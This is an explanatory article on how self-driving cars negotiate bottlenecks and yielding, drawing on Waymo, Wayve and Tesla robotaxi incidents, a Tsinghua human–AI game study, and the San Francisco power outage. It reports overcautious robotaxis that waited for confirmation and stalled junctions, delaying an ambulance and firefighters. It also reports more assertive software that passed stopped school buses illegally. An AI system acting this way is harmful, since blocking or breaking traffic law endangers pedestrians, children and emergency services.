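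Reporters who have ridden in the cars describe competent driving. An Associated Press reporter had only one rough moment on a three-mile loop of North London, when the car braked firmly for a changing light. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* describes a right turn into a busy street where a parked taxi blocked the view to the left. The car crept out until it found a gap and joined the traffic. The planner built by Sadigh and colleagues also crept forward, but Wayve's car does so without a written model of the other driver's rewards.

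These were single rides, and a person sat ready to take over. The London service that Wayve and Uber opened with 15 cars in September 2026 also has a person ready to take over, and Wayve (2026) calls it supervised. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law need a human driver, and that nobody has yet used Britain's separate permit for driverless services. A ride without incident therefore shows that the software can handle a narrow street, but not how often it would get stuck there without that person.

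In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Christian Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane, one-way street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic, and one sighting proves little about how often this happens. But the situation closely resembles Xiaomi's stationary-vehicle test, in which even the better version failed about a quarter of the clips.

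### The Tsinghua experiment

A laboratory makes it easier to test whether copying people is enough to learn their norms. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 adults at Tsinghua University in Beijing, using a simple computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross at right angles. Players can change only their speed. In a balanced game, the vehicle starts twice as far from the crossing point as the pedestrian and moves twice as fast, so the two would arrive together if neither changed speed. In other games, one side starts closer or faster.

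The vehicle and the pedestrian each start with 50 points and lose about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first earns another 50. After a collision, the vehicle scores −100 and the pedestrian −150, for a total of −250. If one holds a steady speed while the other accelerates for a second and crosses first, their scores total about 133.

The participants played in groups of three. In every round, two of them played each other while the third played a programmed opponent, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This produced 3,456 encounters between people. Yang and colleagues sorted these by the pair's combined score and found three principles that separated the smooth encounters from the clumsy ones and the collisions.

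One feature of the best encounters was a predictable outcome. A network trained on the games estimated at each moment how likely it was that the pedestrian would cross first, that the vehicle would, or that they would collide. Uncertainty about the outcome fell quickly in the best encounters and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

In good encounters, the players' values also complemented each other. The researchers calculated each player's social value orientation, expressed as an angle, from their speed and progress. In these encounters the two angles soon added up to about 90°, because one player pushed ahead and the other yielded. The sum was smaller when both pushed ahead and larger when both held back.

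The players in successful encounters were also aware of who had the advantage. The one who was closer or faster at the start tended to go first. When neither had a head start, the vehicle went first more often, presumably because a collision was worse for the pedestrian.

Yang and colleagues then placed five small, fast language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, in these games. They picked 6,924 moments when a person had sped up, slowed down or held a steady speed. A model took over that player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued unchanged, and the trained network estimated the risk of a collision. Three of the models raised the risk without going first any more often. A fourth went first more often but also raised the risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini lowered the risk by giving way too much. Telling the models to predict the other player's intentions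 before acting made hardly any difference.

Adding the three principles to the instructions improved all five language models. Three of them had a lower collision risk than the human players and went first just as often. Because language models respond too slowly to play live, the researchers trained a small network to copy DeepSeek's choices and had it play against 24 new people. Together, the network and the person scored 43% more than two people playing each other.

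In the published scores, people paired with other people averaged about 41.5 points each, or 83 per pair. When a person was paired with the network, the total was about 119, of which the person earned 68 and the network about 51, so most of the gain went to the person. A pair that collides loses the points it would otherwise have earned and also takes the 250-point penalty, so preventing one collision in about every ten encounters would be enough to explain the whole gain.

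The human baseline was also fairly easy to beat. The researchers paid participants by rank, which gave them a reason to compete as well as cooperate. A network trained to copy a model that was told to fear collisions, but not given the three principles, scored about 28% more than the human pairs. This result lends some support to a cautious default, since caution works well when the other player goes first. Adding the principles raised that network's joint score by another 12%. Some of this gain may have come from better information, because the instructions with the principles also included running figures for the uncertainty and the two angles.

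The experiment counts against plain imitation. Networks that Yang and colleagues trained only on the human games scored lower than the one with the principles. The network that learned only from the best encounters did worse than those that learned from a broader mix, apparently because it had never seen anyone recover from a bad start. Reinforcement learning on the game's score alone produced a player that did well at its partners' expense. Adding the principles to the reward produced the player with the highest individual and joint scores of the ten that the researchers compared. That player learned first by imitating the human players and then by reinforcement, the same order as Xiaomi's model.

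Yang and colleagues conclude that norms cannot be learned by imitation and have to be made explicit. Their evidence supports this for small networks and a few thousand games, but a model trained on millions of hours of driving may pick up more. The game also leaves out much of what happens on a street. It has one pedestrian and one vehicle, neither of which can steer, and both players always know each other's exact position and speed. An encounter lasts about six seconds, and a player who crashes loses only points. On a real street, two cars at a bottleneck can pull over or back up, and neither driver knows what the other stands to lose.

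### Learning people's bad habits

Recordings also contain habits that nobody wants a machine to copy, such as rolling through stop signs, which led Tesla to recall software in 2022. Huang and colleagues found that traffic on Michigan highways moved significantly faster than the posted limit, especially where the limit was low, but stayed close to the limit on local roads. Following distances also differ from the rule more on highways. With the values used earlier, RSS requires about 26 m at 15 m/s, and the average driver on a local road would keep 31 m. At 30 m/s it requires 79 m, but the average highway driver would keep only 43 m.

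The third principle from the Tsinghua experiment shows how a bad habit can be mistaken for a norm. It instructed the vehicle to be more assertive because a collision would harm it less. On a real street, a car following this principle would press ahead because the pedestrian would be hurt more. People may well drive this way, but the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to take due care around pedestrians, even those crossing where they should not.

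The experiment suggests that software needs to see encounters that went wrong as well as good driving. Xiaomi's approach keeps the poor examples and labels them. Annotators or other models mark whether each possible path has a problem with safety, compliance or one of the other three criteria, and a separate set of rules rejects paths that break fixed constraints. *DriveFoundry* acknowledges that the rules used for rewards can miss bad proposals, so the car checks the proposals again before it acts. An independent limit such as RSS could be applied at that check.

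### When half the drivers wait

Averaging causes a different problem. Suppose that in otherwise similar recordings of a bottleneck, half the drivers go through at 5 m/s and half stop. A network trained to minimize the squared error will predict 2.5 m/s, a speed none of them drove. If the car rolls into the gap at that speed, the oncoming driver can't tell whether it is going or waiting.

Current models avoid this by proposing several distinct paths and choosing one. On NVIDIA's standard set of test scenes, the best of Alpamayo 1.5's six proposals was on average 0.55 m from the path the human drove over 5 seconds, but the one it selected was 1.34 m away. For Xiaomi's larger model, the figures were 0.56 m and 0.71 m. So the right path is often among the proposals, and the hard part is picking it. At a bottleneck, the choice may depend on small differences in who is nearer or who slowed first.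 The principle of advantage helps with this choice. In the Tsinghua game, two copies of the same network scored higher together when they took account of who had the head start, because one then claimed priority and the other yielded.

### Explaining a learned choice

With RSS, investigators can check a car's choice against a formula, but they cannot do this with a learned planner. When an Auto Trader reporter asked how Wayve's software reads a pedestrian's intent, an executive began the answer with "Physics". The car had just stopped for the one person, out of about five on the sidewalk, who seemed about to cross.

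Models that reason in words partly answer this objection. In 298 difficult scenes, people judged explanations from three models without knowing which model had written each one. An explanation passed only if it identified the right factors and decisions, connected them correctly and invented nothing. Xiaomi's model passed 84.2% of the time, Alpamayo 2 Super 78.5% and Qwen-Drive 68.1%. The judges could check whether an explanation fitted the scene, but not whether the car acted for that reason. A better test is to change one factor and see whether the driving changes as the explanation implies, and *DriveFoundry* acknowledges that such controlled tests are still needed. When its engineers asked the model what it would do if the scene were different, another model scored the answers 61.1 out of 100.

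Explanations also do not guarantee how a car will behave. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications on driving systems that cooperate. It concludes that coordination based on large general-purpose models still lacks safety guarantees that can be verified in real time in open traffic.

### Moving to another city

If the norms are local, a car trained in one city may misread drivers in another. Drivers at an unmarked junction yield to the right in Germany but not in Britain. A driver who slows down can also be more likely to yield in one city than in another, so a car that relies on what it learned in the first city may go too early in the second.

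Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told CBS News that training on millions of hours of driving around the world lets the car understand and respond to places it has never seen and nobody has mapped. Waymo instead first builds a detailed 3D map of each new area. Such a map records lanes and curbs but not who tends to give way, so it does not teach the car local customs. Kendall's argument is plausible for what cities have in common. Parked cars narrow streets everywhere, and a driver who pulls in early is probably yielding in most places. His argument is weaker where customs conflict, because the software has to work out which one applies.

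Public evidence on whether learned driving carries over to new settings is mostly indirect. Wayve's move from Cambridge to London shows that its method can be extended, but its cars could gather new data there. Xiaomi tested its model and NVIDIA's on scenes from clips set aside from training. The selected paths were 12% to 19% less accurate over 5 seconds than on the standard test set, part of which overlaps with public training data. But the new scenes were also deliberately harder, and the test compared clips, not cities. The Tsinghua network played well with people it had not encountered before, but the game and scoring were the same as in training.

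Wayve is testing how well its software generalizes on what it calls a Global Road Trip. A convincing test would run the same version of the software in a city it was trained on and in one it wasn't, and compare how often the safety driver had to step in at bottlenecks. It would also have to record the software's wrong guesses about who was yielding, because an alert safety driver or a courteous local driver can correct for them before they cause an incident.

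## The view that signals, shared protocols and remote staff should settle it

Software that has to predict whether an oncoming driver is yielding will sometimes be wrong, whether an engineer wrote its model of people or it learned one from recordings. Some researchers and companies would rather remove the need to predict. If two cars are stuck at a gap because it is unclear who goes first, a light on the outside of the self-driving car, a radio message between the two cars, or a remote worker watching through the self-driving car's cameras could settle it.

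In the game of chicken, a signal can break the tie when no traffic rule gives anyone priority. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) accept the objection that people rarely use explicit signals in traffic today and mostly manage without them, but argue that a car's movement is least informative when it starts to slow down. The car may be yielding, approaching carefully or unsure what to do, and nobody outside can tell which. The family that Brown and his colleagues describe had this difficulty while waiting at the curb beside a stopped car.

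### A light that shows the car will wait

An external display is a set of lights, text or symbols on the outside of a vehicle that shows other road users what the vehicle will do. Colley and colleagues tested a cyan light band that runs around all four sides of a self-driving car and pulses slowly when the car gives way. They chose a light because it needs no language and shows what the car will do without seeming to instruct anyone.

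Forty people tried the light in virtual reality. Each played a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver, with and without the light, in three scenes, for a total of 18 conditions. One scene was empty, one had bystanders, and in the third another road user crossed the participant's path. Pedestrians crossed a two-lane road, and cyclists rode straight on past self-driving cars that were turning right.

The driver's task was the closest to the example gap. Participants had to turn left at a junction without signs or signals. A self-driving car facing them and a human-driven car on their right were also waiting to turn left. Under German rules, each of the three had to wait for another. The self-driving car stopped to let the participant go.

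| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

The light made people feel safer and more confident whether they were driving, cycling or walking. Drivers entered the junction a little over a second sooner with it, but cyclists took longer, and pedestrians' times did not differ significantly.

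The introductory text told participants that the strip would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross, although Colley and colleagues say they did not explain the light because they wanted to know whether people would understand it unaided. The study is therefore a fair test of a standard signal that everyone would learn, but it does not show how someone seeing the light for the first time would react. The participants were also between 21 and 30 years old, and most were students in Germany.

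Some participants complained that the light came too late. It blinked only once the car had stopped, and by then they could tell from the stop that it was yielding. Colley and colleagues recommend signalling 3 to 5 seconds before the car reaches the gap. At 5 m/s, that is 15 to 25 m away, early enough for the oncoming driver to keep moving.

### When the light is wrong or meant for someone else

In the experiment, every self-driving car that lit its band then gave way. No participant met a car that lit it by mistake, or one that announced it would go first. The higher trust scores therefore cannot show whether people would trust the light too much, a danger that Colley and colleagues list among the open problems.

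In the running example, the light is enough on its own for an oncoming driver who starts from even odds only if it is at least 99.5 times as likely to come on when the car is going to wait as when it is going to go. If the car always lights the band before waiting, it can light it in no more than about 1 in 100 of the encounters in which it goes. A car that stops whenever it is unsure and soon starts again would fail this test if it lit the band at every stop. Its developer could avoid the problem by making the light a commitment, so that the planner must keep the car still while the light is on and turn the light off some time before setting off.

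A light on all four sides also doesn't show whom it is meant for. Suppose the self-driving car pulls in to let an oncoming van through the gap while a pedestrian stands at the curb. The van's driver reads the light correctly, but the pedestrian may take it as an invitation and step out just as the van clears the gap and the car sets off. In the pedestrian scene of the experiment, the cars in the far lane did not stop at all, so anyone who took the light as a general all-clear would have walked into traffic. Participants seem to have been more careful than that, since they waited about 18 seconds before stepping into the road when a cyclist was going to cross their path, compared with about 14 in the empty scene. Colley and colleagues still want more research on encounters with several people at once.

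They reject a separate display for each kind of road user because the displays would cover the car in messages, and the same person may walk, cycle and drive on one day. They prefer one signal for everybody, which requires a standard. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical report on such signals in 2018, and Colley and colleagues describe this work as first efforts. Even choosing a color is difficult. Some participants wanted amber or red because cyan was hard to see on a white car, but both colors already have a meaning in traffic.

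Until such a standard exists, a driver in a city with three robotaxi companies may have to learn three signals. Even with a standard, if the light can only mean "I am waiting", two cautious robotaxis that meet at the gap would both light up and wait.

### An agreement by radio

Two self-driving cars could message each other directly, using a very short protocol for the example gap. Each car broadcasts which gap it is approaching, when it expects to get there, and a random number. The car with the earlier time goes first. If the times are within half a second of each other, the car with the higher random number goes first. The other car replies that it will wait, and the car going first enters only after receiving this reply.

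Unlike human drivers at a four-way stop, the two cars cannot disagree about which arrived first, even if one arrival time is slightly off, because both apply the rule to the same two broadcast times. If a reply is lost, both cars wait and the car that must yield resends it a tenth of a second later, so a radio fault can delay the cars but cannot send both into the gap. A formal safety rule such as RSS can still run beneath the protocol in case one car does not act as agreed.

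The protocol works like a coin toss that both cars can see, so it cuts the average loss from 9.95 seconds per car to 2.5 seconds. That loss no longer depends on how heavily the designers penalize a crash.

Human drivers don't send or receive the message, so the protocol helps at the gap only if both cars have it. If 1% of the vehicles on a street had it and all vehicles mixed evenly, it would help in one meeting out of 10,000, and at 10% it would help in one out of 100. The radio strategies that Xing and colleagues simulated reduced delays at a junction where every vehicle was automated, and no city is close to that.

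Robotaxis, however, gather around depots and busy pickup points, so they meet each other more often than they would if they were spread evenly through traffic. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes several Waymo cars stopping traffic in both directions in the South of Market district because one had trouble entering a garage. A company could give its own cars a protocol for these encounters without waiting for its rivals to agree to one.

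### Robotaxis facing robotaxis

People who argue that a protocol is missing usually cite standoffs between robotaxis, which the public knows about mostly from bystanders' phone videos. A video from November 15, 2024, described in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, shows a case much like the example. Two Waymo cars had stopped behind an Amazon van. A third Waymo, coming the other way, had stopped while apparently trying to pass the same van, and a fourth was behind it. All four cars belonged to one company, so an agreement about which direction should go first would not have required an industry standard.

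The best-known standoff is weaker evidence. In the incident that Carscoops described, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end residential street in San Francisco on December 6, 2025. Waymo told KTVU that all the cars were unoccupied and that two had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) says the third came from the other direction and appeared to stop when it sensed them. Residents could not get out until a Waymo employee came.

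A protocol might have prevented the contact by letting one car finish its turn before the other moved. Once the two had touched, they were no longer stuck over who should go first, and the third car had no way through. The AI expert Banafa, quoted by California Insider, blames the way each car acts on its own to stay safe, which can cause confusion when they face each other in a tight space.

In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox met on a narrow street in Austin, Texas. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, posted the video and remarked that cars trained to deal with erratic humans now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. The fullest account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It relies on the video and the description from the person who filmed it, and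 includes no statement from any of the companies.

According to that account, cars were parked on both sides and the Waymo and the Zoox came face to face. The Waymo kept edging forward, and the Cybercab tried to reverse to make room. After repeated movements back and forth, none of them had got through. The article attributes the deadlock to the lack of any way for different companies' cars to negotiate priority. But if the description is right, one car was pressing ahead and another was giving way, which normally settles a bottleneck. The yielding car seems to have had nowhere to go. A message saying which car had priority would not have solved that, so a useful protocol would also have to let the cars agree on which one backs up and into which space.

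Another Austin standoff followed within days. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts and photographs by the Cybercab's passenger. The passenger wrote that a Waymo had turned right at a light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as a second Waymo came up behind. Traffic law settles this case easily, since the first Waymo should not have been in that lane, but a car still had to back up, and the Cybercab could not. The two Waymos could have cleared the road if the one in front of the Cybercab had been able to signal the one behind it to make room.

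These cases show that robotaxis can block each other, but not how often. Videos of successful meetings do not spread, and none of these accounts includes a count of how many times such cars pass each other without trouble.

### What remote staff can do

When cars cannot sort out an encounter themselves, staff at a distance can answer a driverless car's questions or suggest a path, which is called remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car starts the exchange. For example, if traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, it may send a question about which lane they close. The person who answers sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question.

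Staff can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car checks the proposal against what it senses and may decline it. In one of Waymo's illustrations, a truck needs to get past on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but staff cleared the way by guiding the car across one to make more room. A priority rule could not have produced this solution, because someone had to judge that using the driveway was acceptable for a moment.

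Remote staff do not watch the cars, however. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and that they respond only when a car sends a request. The median one-way data delay is 150 milliseconds to the American centers and 250 to those abroad, but a person still has to look at the scene and decide. Waiting at the example gap takes 5 seconds, so staff can end a standoff there but will usually be too slow to prevent one.

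Most companies do not let remote staff drive. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, cites an industry best practice under which remote staff may inform or advise the driving system but may not drive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla's staff may take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph. That would let them back a car out of a blocked gap, but it makes delay more dangerous. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and a car moving at 10 mph covers about 1.3 m in that time. Tesla gave no figures for its own delay.

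Remote staff can give wrong advice even when they don't steer the car. The investigation cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car could have rejected the information. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman argues that companies describe their staff as giving mere hints in order to escape accountability for removing safety drivers too soon. The school bus case supports at least part of this argument, because a hint was enough to cause an illegal maneuver.

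All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot know how many of the encounters that robotaxis appear to settle alone depended on a person's answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. California law sets the order in which vehicles cross a junction with dead signals, and Waymo had programmed its cars to treat such junctions as four-way stops. But a car would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before it crossed, and it waited until they answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

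The most detailed account is a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

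The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the others someone had to retrieve it. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals, which matches the remaining 4%. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the filing's figure is for stops, not cars. The average was about two long stops for each car in the area.

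Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have had no long stop. That share is a poor measure of the effect on traffic, because one car stopped in a junction can hold up everyone behind it.

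In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025), a passenger describes one of the stops. The car had coped with quieter streets, even with people crossing, but it stopped in front of a very busy junction a minute from his destination. He waited, tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, and walked home. He thought the car could not work out what to do about all the people on foot. If so, the dead signal was only part of the problem, since treating the junction as a four-way stop does not determine when a car can get through a steady stream of pedestrians.

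The effects on emergency services were more serious. According to Waymo's filing, first responders had to move two of its cars. At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the hearing also included video of city buses stuck behind the cars.

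### Why the staff could not keep up

A calculation with invented workloads shows how an outage can overwhelm staff who normally cope. If each of the 3,000 cars of February 2026 normally sends one request every two hours, the staff receive 25 requests a minute. If each answer takes one minute, the 70 people can answer 70 a minute.

Suppose that 829 of the cars each reach a dark signal after every four minutes of driving and ask for confirmation at half of those signals. These cars alone would send about 104 requests a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough cars are waiting. By then each car waits seven to eight minutes for an answer, and about 400 of the 829 are waiting at any moment. If the cars asked at only one dark signal in five, the whole fleet would send about 60 requests a minute and the staff could keep up.

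Waymo's remedies follow the same reasoning. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions to remote staff. An internal alert also warns staff when questions about dead signals suddenly increase. Both should help in another power cut, but they would help less in an emergency that made every car send questions about something else at once.

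Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo's account of the backlog largely supports this, but the cars' design made the backlog possible. The cars sent requests to remote staff about junctions they could usually handle and would not move until someone answered.

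Before Waymo published its account of the outage, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the power cut might have interrupted the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have handled the queue of requests badly. Waymo's filing fits the last explanation best, because the cars' requests did reach the staff but the answers were delayed.

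Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer each request separately may free a car that is still stuck behind another, when they have to free the front car first. Nobody was coordinating the cars as a group in the standoffs either. One dispatcher with authority over several cars could have sorted out the four Waymos at the Amazon van, but Waymo's staff answer questions from individual cars.

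Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that a California regulator was looking into the stalled cars within days. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should go further and demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo told the Utilities Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address.

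California Public Utilities Commission staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion to more of California (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks, citing the December outage. The staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads. Their own review covered only Waymo's plan for passenger safety, so they made no finding on what went wrong in December.

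## Does caution or assertiveness cause more trouble on the road?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars blocked junctions because they waited for a person to confirm that they could go. Going without confirmation would have kept the streets clearer, but a car might have hit somebody in the dark. People who work on self-driving cars disagree about which risk matters more. Some say a hesitant car is itself a hazard because it stops unexpectedly, delays ambulances and buses, and tempts other drivers to swerve around it. Others reply that the best argument for self-driving cars is that they crash less often than people, and that an assertive car gives up some of that safety to save a few seconds.

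Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. Other companies must report their crashes but do not publish how far their cars travel without a human driver, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Waymo also changed its cars' driving style in 2025, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

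### Crashes by type

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas. By Waymo's comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal one than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of fault. The differences between crash types are more relevant to caution and assertiveness.

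| Injury crashes by type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Side by side, as in lane changes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
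| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The method behind these categories comes from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

The junction figure is the most favorable result for Waymo, but it is weak evidence of how well the cars negotiate. Many human crashes at junctions probably involve a driver who ran a red light or did not look, and a robotaxi can avoid those mistakes without any skill at reading other people.

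Waymo's cars have 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than expected of human drivers, but these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of roughly 183), compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Critics of hesitant cars would predict this larger share, since a car that stops for no visible reason is likely to get hit from behind. However, the benchmark counts vehicles, and an ordinary rear-end crash involves one vehicle that strikes and one that gets struck, so the average driver is in the front vehicle in half of these crashes. A robotaxi that never ran into anyone but got hit from behind as often as the average driver would therefore have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which is close to Waymo's reduction.

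Even if another driver ran into the back of a Waymo in all 88 crashes, Waymo's cars were hit only about 4% more often than an average driver. Chance could shift a count of 88 by about a fifth either way, so the true excess might be as high as about a quarter. If Waymo's cars hit others in some of the 88, the excess would be smaller or would disappear. Hesitation may therefore cause some rear-end injuries, but it cannot be causing a large number of extra ones. Waymo doesn't publish fault or count separately the crashes in which its car was standing still. It does list the identifiers of the federal crash reports, so an outside researcher could try to work this out.

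Head-on collisions are the crash type closest to the example gap. Waymo's cars had 9 that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. Human drivers drifting across the center line may have caused some of the 9. Two cars scraping each other between parked cars at 5 m/s would seldom set off an airbag, so these figures don't measure how often such encounters end in contact.

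The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. It does not count a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, or one caused by a driver who brakes hard to avoid an assertive robotaxi. The human benchmark has the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but the argument over caution and assertiveness is partly about this kind of harm.

The independent IIHS study covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The smaller reduction in San Francisco could be because very careful cars get into minor collisions in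 dense traffic, but there are several other possible explanations. The published results do not separate rear-end crashes or crashes at junctions.

### Blocked streets are harder to count

Nobody publishes comparable figures for delay. The fullest public count covers only the day of the power cut. On ordinary days, a blocked street is recorded only if somebody films it or complains. Police citations do not supply the missing data either, because as late as December 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, officers in California could not cite a car that had no driver.

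Even if Waymo's cars rarely blocked a street, the delays would add up. Waymo was providing more than 450,000 paid rides a week in January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a request for permission to expand in California. If one ride in a thousand blocked a street for two minutes, that would make 450 blockages and 15 hours of obstruction a week. The real rate is not known outside the company and could be ten times higher or lower.

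An injury crash leads to a federal report, and a school bus's own camera may catch a car that passes it, but a car that hesitates at a gap for a minute leaves no official record. Anyone who judges caution and assertiveness from official records alone will therefore tend to underestimate the trouble that caution causes.

### "Confidently assertive"

Until 2025, Waymo's cars had a reputation for politeness. They let others go first at stop signs and reliably made room for a driver trying to get around a car that was turning left. One regular rider told The Wall Street Journal that she used to avoid taking them downtown. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture.

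Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. His one concrete example was that a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line if needed to get around a stopped delivery truck, because it also should not obstruct traffic.

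People on the street noticed Waymo's more assertive driving. In September 2025, a San Francisco driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel and compared them to aggressive New York taxis. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo waiting at a crosswalk accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo that made a U-turn in front of them despite a sign forbidding it. In a second-hand account, a Waymo rolled through a stop, though the company says its cars are designed to stop completely. One rider who used to avoid Waymos downtown now takes them there and thinks they drive about as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass other cars closer than she expects.

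These are anecdotes, and some may have nothing to do with driving style. Missing a no-U-turn sign, for example, is an ordinary mistake. The crash record is a better test. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It was then driving two million miles a week, so it would have reached about 120 million by mid-September, when people began to remark on the change. At about 170 million miles, Waymo's totals showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. At 271 million miles the reduction was still 82%, and the reduction in serious injuries had grown from 92% to 95%.

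If the rate of injury crashes had doubled over the last 101 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 75%. A 10% increase would have lowered it only to 81%, a change that rounding could hide. Assertive driving has therefore not caused a large increase in injuries, though a small one remains possible. Other software improvements and the shift of mileage between cities could also have hidden some harm.

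Raw crash counts are misleading here. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or a stop sign extended from its side. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traces the problem to software features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles such as buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle and move it on to clear the way.

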